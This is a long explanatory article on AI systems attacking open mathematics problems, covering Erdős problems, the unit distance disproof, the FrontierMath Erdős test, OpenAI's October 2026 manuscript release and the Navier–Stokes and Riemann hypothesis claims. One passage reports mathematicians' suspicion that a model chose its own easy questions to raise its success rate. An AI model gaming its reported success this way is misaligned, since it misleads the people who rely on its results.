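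Because the proofs cover every input, a program cannot pass by working only on tested cases. The formal specifications must still match the intended problems, and DeepMind has published them with the verified solutions for others to inspect. The team measured the savings against earlier programs it chose, and choosing inefficient ones would make the savings look larger. Even after these savings, the full simulations would probably need more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will have.

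## Open mathematical problems solved in bulk, from Erdős's list to OpenAI's October 2026 release

AlphaEvolve needs a score that rises as its attempts improve, and most open problems in mathematics don't provide one. They require a proof, and a proof with one missing step may be worthless. From 2025, companies had language models attempt such problems by writing out an argument, as a mathematician would. Each attempt cost little, so the companies could run a model on an entire list of problems and publish whatever worked.

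The list used most often comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed problems throughout his life, sometimes with a cash prize. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected over a thousand of them on a website since 2023. A few are among the best-known questions in their fields, while others are remarks in old papers that hardly anyone had followed up.

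### The claim that OpenAI withdrew in October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. The post soon disappeared, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

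The literature search was still useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI report that solutions to the ten problems were already in print, and that mathematicians had spent a fair amount of effort on problems others had already solved. At the end of that month, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, but nobody knew how many of them were actually unsolved.

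### The first new solutions, and how many attempts they took

In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these problems as low-hanging fruit. Number 397 had already appeared on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Number 728 had been open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods. Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but it can't show whether someone had already solved the problem.

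Google DeepMind had meanwhile made a more systematic attempt, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe with its failures included. In December 2025 they ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent checked its own solutions in ordinary language and discarded most of them. Mathematicians graded the rest:

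| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 |
| Passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Clear enough for people to grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Over two thirds of the gradable solutions that passed Aletheia's check were wrong. The mathematicians did not grade the other 488 problems, so Aletheia may have solved a few of those too.

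Fifty of the 63 correct solutions answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. This is the same problem of statement fidelity, though no Lean code was involved. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often Aletheia took a technical term in a valid sense, but not the one the site uses.

The longest and hardest step was finding out whether the correct solutions were new. The team's count of new solutions fell from nine to five as they and outside experts searched the literature. For instance, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and nobody involved can tell where it came from.

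The five new solutions came from 700 attempts, a success rate of 0.7%. Two of them were complete, and the other three each answered only one part of a question. The team thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and found it highly plausible that people had already discovered all of them but considered them too unimportant to publish. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could have solved any of them easily.

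### The unit distance conjecture

Some people took such results to mean that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. Bloom responded on 16 April 2026 with a list of ten that certainly weren't, as he recalls in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had settled one of the ten.

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row with unit spacing give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

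Erdős found a better way to use the grid, by choosing a distance that separates many pairs of its points. On a grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four of them lie straight along the grid lines, and eight lie three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². If you shrink the grid until 5 becomes the unit, n points make nearly 6n pairs at distance 1. Starting with the distance √1105 instead gives 32 directions and nearly 16n pairs. But a longer distance needs a larger grid, or else too many points are close to the edge, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

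He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which n points can be arranged to give at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. This bound beats an ordinary grid only for enormous n. For a million points, it gives about 1.2 million pairs, fewer than the grid's two million.

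### How the counterexample works

The starting point is to write the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers, the Gaussian integers, factor into primes as ordinary whole numbers do, and some ordinary primes split into two factors among them. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Now take one factor of each and multiply:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i.

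Both points are √65 from zero, because 4² + 7² and 8² + 1² both equal 65. Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of directions, which is why Erdős's grid works, but it also makes the distance longer.

The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. Adding roots such as √5 and √13 to the Gaussian integers gives larger systems in which a single prime can split into many factors. In a suitable system of dimension 2f, the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations. The number of points in the arrangement also grows exponentially with f. If there are n = A^f points, each with B^f others at distance 1, and A and B are constants greater than 1, then each point has n^δ such neighbours, where δ = log B / log A does not depend on f. With the made-up values A = 1,000 and B = 1.1, δ would be about 0.014.

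Numbers in such a system have f complex coordinates, but a point in the plane has only one. The proof therefore takes a bounded region of the high-dimensional space and plots one coordinate of every number in it. In the systems used here, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number shifts every coordinate by exactly one unit, so enough pairs stay inside the region.

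The remaining difficulty is that number systems usually become more complicated as they grow, which can cancel the gain in directions. Number theorists already knew how to avoid this. Golod and Shafarevich's work yields infinite towers of number systems in which the complexity per dimension stays bounded, and other researchers had shown how to make chosen primes split at every level of the tower.

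The model's argument required that many primes split. Sawin noticed that one was enough, and Alon and colleagues used this to write a proof a few pages long. With their example primes, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which still refutes the conjecture.

### What mathematicians wrote about the result

Noga Alon of Princeton believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. The Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. But he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. A proof seemed to need a major new idea, while he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

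Gowers suggests judging a proof by the length of the list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, his first hint is to look for a counterexample. Another hint, from Sawin, is to use number systems of growing dimension while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that the full list would be fairly short, and that the list for a famous earlier proof about distances between points would be considerably longer.

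A short hint can still be hard to think of. Sawin explains that if you pick any one number system and take ever larger regions of it, you get exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying systems of limited dimension. He also thought of letting the dimension grow, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often fails after a lot of work. Most people weren't looking for a counterexample, because Erdős had always maintained that the conjecture was true. Arul Shankar read the model's published reasoning and found that it had spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample.

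Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the construction if someone had assembled them a month earlier, asked them for a counterexample and got them to put in as much time as they later spent on the model's proof. Nobody had any particular reason to do this. If she is right, the result was within human capacity, although no one had achieved it. But she may be overestimating people, since she made this judgement after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns that readers are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

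People understand this result well enough that they shortened the proof and generalised the result within weeks. Bloom thinks it shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than anyone suspected, although it provides no new geometric tools. Wood objected that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work. A person who left out such references presumably did not know of the work, but a model trained on the literature has in some sense already seen it.

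### Why successes mean little without the number of attempts

OpenAI found the counterexample while running its model on what it called a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the collection. Wood pointed out that the result doesn't show the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an early version of its model GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

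Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." A list of ten solved problems therefore doesn't show whether the model attempted twelve or ten thousand. A model that solved ten of twelve would probably solve the next problem it was given, while one that solved ten of ten thousand would probably fail. Without the number of attempts, readers also can't work out the cost of each discovery, which includes the cost of the failed attempts.

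Tao's remark appears at the start of *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tries to supply the missing figures. The paper describes a test that Adamczewski and Bloom built for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Bloom picked the 65 problems that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open on his site, and they became 68 conjectures in Lean. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean without help or internet access.

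GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and its total rose to five:

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers with no repeated subset sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74: networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
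| 126: prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548: trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Counting only the cheapest successes greatly understates the cost. They add up to $1,586, so a company could truthfully announce that its model had resolved five important problems for less than $1,600, even though all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolved conjecture.

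Problem 1 illustrates the level of difficulty. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in the 1930s how small the largest of n such numbers could be, and conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The smallest anyone had achieved before Astra was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as you like if n is large enough. It also solved the problem during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score because they had metered the run at another model's prices, and the attempt had exceeded the $300 limit at Astra's own prices.

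The difference between Astra's 3% and Aletheia's 0.7% does not show that AI systems improved by a factor of four, because Aletheia's successes came from the easiest problems on the site and this test used some of the hardest. The score may even understate Astra's ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if Mathlib lacks the standard results it needs. But 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures were each attempted two to five times without success.

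Lean verification leaves little doubt that the five solutions are correct, but understanding them will take longer. The proof for problem 548 is short and elegant. Bloom finds the proof for problem 571 the most difficult and expects that even working out how it relates to earlier research will take some time.

Selection matters less when judging whether an AI system can solve a famous problem at all, because one correct proof is enough. The unit distance result provided one in May, whatever else OpenAI had tried. Selection also does not affect a proof's originality, which people have to judge case by case. One of the ten August results answered the soficity problem, a question about infinite groups. Scientific American reports that the proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and one mathematician thinks this shows that people had not been stuck.

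### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was a far larger set of 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model that had produced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. The manuscripts belong to 372 "result families", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A family is a group of related papers, such as a main theorem and its consequences. Reports of "over 300" or "372" solved problems therefore count families, some of which contain only partial solutions.

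The claims include an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

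Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some of those without Lean proofs might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

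The first errors emerged within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The wrong sign was in one argument, but it invalidated a construction that two other papers relied on. Infobae credits outside experts with noticing it, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, because nobody can have read most of the release carefully in a day.

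Nobody has taken responsibility for checking the whole collection. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, formed in September, about how to publish the results, but the group has not endorsed them. The company has promised workshops and conferences to study them. Specialists who looked at the papers closest to their own work had mixed impressions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at did better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems among the results and couldn't make sense of it.

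That colleague could use a Lean proof to confirm that the result is true, but not to understand why. The unformalised papers have no such proof, so he cannot check one unless he can follow its argument. Checking them places a heavy burden on a small number of people. Nine mathematicians put their names to the explanation of the unit distance proof alone, and one of them, Victor Wang, thought that checking had gone smoothly partly because the argument was so short. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, but Michael Douglas of Harvard saw it as the beginning of a new era.

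This time OpenAI did say how many problems it had posed to the model, roughly 4,000. The 372 families would therefore be a success rate of about 9% if each family answered one problem and all of them were correct. Either assumption could be wrong, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may also have solved easier problems that don't appear. Sutherland wants the company to release the thousands of unsolved problems as well, so that others can see what kinds of problem the model fails to solve.

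Even that might not be enough to interpret the 9%. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had generated them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. A system that chooses its own questions can raise its success rate by choosing ones it is likely to answer, much as the easiest of Erdős's problems were solved first. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this.

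## The Navier–Stokes problem and the dispute over its solution

On 8 September 2026, a month before the October release, OpenAI announced its most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem produced by the same model. The question is whether the standard equations for flowing water and air can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

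### The equations and what a singularity is

For a fluid of constant density that cannot be compressed, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with its acceleration on the left and the forces on the right.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∂u/∂t | How fast the velocity at a fixed point changes |
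| (u · ∇)u | How fast a parcel's velocity changes because it moves to where the flow is different, as when water enters a narrower pipe |
| −∇p | The push from high pressure towards low pressure |
| νΔu | Viscosity, the friction that evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring parcels |
| f | Any outside force, such as stirring |
| ∇ · u = 0 | As much fluid enters any small region as leaves it |

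The difficulty comes mostly from the second term. If you double the velocity everywhere, that term becomes four times as large, while the viscosity term only doubles. Fast motion can therefore reinforce itself more quickly than viscosity smooths it out.

A finite-time singularity, or blowup, happens if the fluid's speed somewhere grows without limit as a definite moment approaches. A speed of 1/(1 − t), for example, is 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and has no value at t = 1. A speed that doubles every second also becomes enormous, but is finite at every moment. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a singularity would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

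In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but not that these stay smooth. Mathematicians can bound the fluid's total energy, but this isn't enough to prove smoothness. If no outside force acts on a flow, halving all its lengths, doubling its speeds and making it run four times as fast gives another flow that satisfies the equations. The new flow has half the energy, because its volume is an eighth of the original and its squared speed is four times as large. A flow could therefore concentrate into smaller and faster whirls without running out of energy.

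Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, made this obstacle precise. He modified the equations while keeping their energy balance and essentially all the standard estimates, and showed that solutions of the modified equations can blow up. A proof that real flows stay smooth would therefore have to use some finer property of the original equations.

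### The four statements

Clay's official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, offers four ways to win the prize:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | What has to be proved | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | Every smooth flow stays smooth forever | None |
| B | A box whose opposite sides connect | Every smooth flow stays smooth forever | None |
| C | Infinite space | Some smooth flow breaks down | Allowed, if smooth |
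| D | A box whose opposite sides connect | Some smooth flow breaks down | Allowed, if smooth |

A and C could both be true, because a fluid might break down under a particular outside force but always stay smooth without one. A proof of C would still meet Clay's terms.

C is difficult because the force must be smooth. You can write down any flow, including one that blows up, and define the force as whatever balances the first equation. But that force usually becomes infinite too, so the flow doesn't count.

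### The vortex in OpenAI's proof

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a flow that starts from rest and blows up at time 1, while the force stays smooth. The flow centres on a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals inwards, spinning faster as it approaches the axis, and escapes upwards and downwards, which makes room for more.

The vortex shrinks as the singularity approaches. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes about ten times narrower and the fluid in it moves about ten times faster. The core's height shrinks slightly more slowly than its width, so it becomes more slender. Its volume falls by a factor of nearly 1,000 and its squared speed rises by a little over 100, so its energy falls by almost a factor of ten, even though the speed grows without limit. Viscosity constantly carries some of the spin outwards, but the inflow more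 than replaces it.

Further out, the fluid circles the axis, more slowly at greater distances. The outer flow needs no force to sustain it and the core needs almost none, but joining them would require a force that becomes infinite in the ring between them. The proof fills this ring with small pulses, in which the fluid moves rapidly back and forth. Their average velocity around the ring is zero, but they still carry angular momentum outwards, because fluid moving outwards spins faster than its surroundings and fluid moving inwards spins more slowly. With the right pulses, this transport replaces the infinite part of the force.

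A tiny outside force starts each pulse. The pulse grows by drawing energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid, until viscosity damps it. As the vortex shrinks, the construction uses pulses on ever finer scales, and further corrections remove the remaining errors. The theorem covers every positive viscosity and proves statement C. The whole flow stays within a bounded region, so it also fits in a box, which proves statement D.

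### The agent run and what the researchers did

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it found the proof. On 1 September, researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had just seen a large jump in the performance of a model still in training, so they used that model to run groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

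The researchers also posed easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. This persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that then succeeded.

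That group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. On this problem alone, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens (word fragments). Reading that much text without a break would take a person more than 700 years. The Next Web reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

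In OpenAI's account, people decided which problems should get more agents, chose the Euler proof as a starting point and arranged for the groups to share their ideas. The account doesn't credit any person with a mathematical idea, but nobody knows whether the agents would have succeeded without people's decisions.

### The dispute over origin and credit

The rumour was inaccurate, but it was based on real work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working together privately on blowups in fluids. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and kept their drafts in Codex. According to Buckmaster, by 15 August they had a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. They published it on 7 September, the evening before OpenAI's announcement.

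They had built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed similar blowups with rougher forces. Tao (2026) explains that this approach repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each correction until it dominates, and then the next one is added. Tao called the new Euler result a remarkable achievement. He also saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the method to Navier–Stokes, according to RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*. Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey was more cautious. Viscosity smooths a flow, and she doubted that repeating the same techniques would be enough.

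Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then used the same method on the full problem, Howlett reported in Scientific American (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). He thought almost nobody else was approaching the Clay problem through a smooth force, and he doubted that a model would choose this route within days. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts in Codex. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

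OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its publication. It acknowledged that they had obtained the forced Euler result first and said it had offered a joint announcement. In its first statement, it said that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, it later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training.

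The pair's work clearly influenced OpenAI's timing, since the company says the rumour prompted its effort. The rumour probably helped even if it contained no mathematics, because people try harder when they believe a problem can be solved. It is harder to tell whether the pair's ideas influenced the proof. The proof's use of an outside force is weak evidence of a leak, since statements C and D explicitly mention one and OpenAI assigned those statements to separate groups.

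Howlett reports that OpenAI's method is similar to the pair's, while OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Each is partly right. In both methods, a large flow amplifies small disturbances. But Tao says that in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach the disturbances barely affect the large flow, whereas in OpenAI's the pulses are meant to act on it, and the vortex itself reaches infinite speed. The agents therefore probably did not simply adapt the Euler proof, though a hint could still have helped them.

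Outsiders can't settle the question about training data because they have no access to the model or the data OpenAI trained it on. In a New York Times column summarised in The Week's *Proof*, Zeynep Tufekci asked whether OpenAI itself could tell. Anthropic faced much the same question two weeks later over the enzymes Claude's agents had picked out.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa may have the strongest claim to more credit. They had spent years developing forced blowups, which both sides worked on, but the historical introduction to OpenAI's paper doesn't mention either mathematician. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, imagined the prize going to the two of them and pointed out that Clay's rules would allow it to include people whose earlier work was crucial in an award.

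Twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a statement on 11 September that criticised the mismatch between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. One of them, James Maynard of Oxford, said the episode could have been a wonderful demonstration of people and AI working together but had turned into a bitter and chaotic fight, as quoted by the Bulgarian site Actualno in *AI реши задача на 90 години*.

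### The claim without an outside force

Many mathematicians were less interested in statement C than in how a fluid behaves without an external force. The force in OpenAI's proof stays finite, so it doesn't simply push the fluid to infinite speed. But it has to match the flow precisely at every point and moment, and nothing in nature would supply such a force. The proof therefore leaves open whether a fluid's own motion can produce a singularity.

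On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that smooth solutions can break down without an external force, both in infinite space and in a box. If they are right, statements A and B are false, and C and D are true because a force of zero is smooth. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* therefore calls this result stronger than OpenAI's.

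The claimed proof has not been fully verified. The pair published about 600,000 lines of Lean code, but the code assumes that a particular numerical profile exists (Faisal, 2026, *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*). Lean has therefore checked only that the equations blow up if a profile with the required properties exists.

The evidence for the profile is a data file, which the authors call a certificate. They published only its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Once the file appears, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the authors haven't changed it, but not that its numbers are right. Faisal reports that a separate check is also unpublished. It uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, so that rounding errors can't lead to a false conclusion. The authors also changed their code late and didn't rebuild the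 package before publishing it.

According to the paper, the file "will be released soon". It was still unavailable when the latest report on it, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, appeared within a week of the announcement. Until the authors release it, nobody else can check the proof completely. Buckmaster admitted that the text was unpolished and written largely with the help of language models. He explained that "after last time, we couldn't risk waiting", so the September dispute had already made other researchers publish earlier than they would have liked.

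### What has been checked

There are now four closely related blowup results, and the evidence for them differs:

| Blowup result | Who announced it first | Formal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, with a smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September | Lean proof |
| Euler, without a force | OpenAI, September | Lean proof |
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth force | OpenAI, September | Lean proof |
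| Navier–Stokes, without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November | Lean proof that depends on the unreleased file |

For Euler without a force there is also a proof written for human readers, which Buckmaster and Alpöge published in November with Matei Coiculescu.

Only the third result answers Clay's question. The notes to OpenAI's Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describe the two Navier–Stokes theorems in terms that match statements C and D. Actualno reports that experts believe the proof is technically correct. But UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reports that people have not yet verified it with the same confidence as the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

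*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* argues that the written proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the Lean code. If so, Lean has checked the theorem but not the 166 pages of explanation, which are also hard to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, told reporters that the paper was not written for people and would need serious rewriting before the field could learn much from it. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further and deny that OpenAI has solved the problem. They argue that a certified answer isn't a solution until mathematicians can understand the proof and use it. Clay's wording of C requires only a proof, so their objection concerns what mathematicians want from one.

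On 11 September, the Clay Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign that the company doubted whether a forced blowup would qualify, but Fefferman's statement of the problem explicitly allows one.

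## The Riemann hypothesis, proved and checked before it was understood

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics and one of the Millennium Prize Problems. His Navier–Stokes paper with Buckmaster came out the same day, and Understanding AI observed that it would have been huge news on any other day. Alpöge published the Riemann proof only as Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, when nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood it.

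### The zeta function and the primes

For any number s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

In the 18th century Leonhard Euler noticed that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

Each factor is a sum: the first is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …, and the second is 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …. If you multiply these sums out, 1/12ˢ appears exactly once, as 1/4ˢ times 1/3ˢ, because 12 factors into primes in only one way. The same is true of every other whole number, so the function contains complete information about the primes.

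In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s = a + bi, including those for which the sum has no finite value. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these "trivial" zeros are well understood. It also has infinitely many other zeros, all with a real part a between 0 and 1, and the first of these is at about 1/2 + 14.13i. Riemann's hypothesis is that a is exactly 1/2 for all of them, which would put them on one vertical line, the critical line.

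The zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a simple estimate. Near x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and adding up these proportions gives the estimate. Each zero adds a correction that rises and falls like a wave as x grows. If the zero's real part is a, the height of the wave grows roughly like xᵃ. Zeros off the line would come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, such as 0.3 and 0.7, so even one would imply a wave that grows faster than √x. If every zero is on the line, the error never gets much larger than √x.

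For the first trillion numbers, the estimate of about 37.6 billion primes is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The hypothesis guarantees an error of at most about 1.1 million. This guarantee is more useful where there are too many primes to count. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, it means that roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are right, whereas a zero with real part 3/4 could leave only about the first quarter right.

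The proof also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. One of them is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, whose zeros govern how evenly the primes split between those one more and those one less than a multiple of four. The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about the zeros of these functions. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming one hypothesis or the other, and those that need only the versions proved here now hold unconditionally. For example, Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a fast test for prime numbers never errs if the generalised hypothesis is true. The proof has no immediate practical use, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out, and it doesn't help anyone factor large numbers.

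### The August result on the zeros

Computers had found trillions of zeros on the critical line and none off it, but this proves nothing about the infinitely many others. Mathematicians had therefore tried to prove that at least a fixed share of all the zeros is on the line, and over the decades they had raised the proven share to 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

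Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, and most of the rest checked the arguments. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

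The new argument combines a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with a paper by Bombieri from 2000. It uses an expression to which zeros on the line contribute positively and zeros off it negatively, and an inequality that limits how much can be negative. A simple inequality of this type implies that if a list of numbers adds up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers must be positive, because 10²/20 = 5.

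The paper names Claude as its author, and Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, take responsibility for communicating it. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Claude also helped produce a Lean proof.

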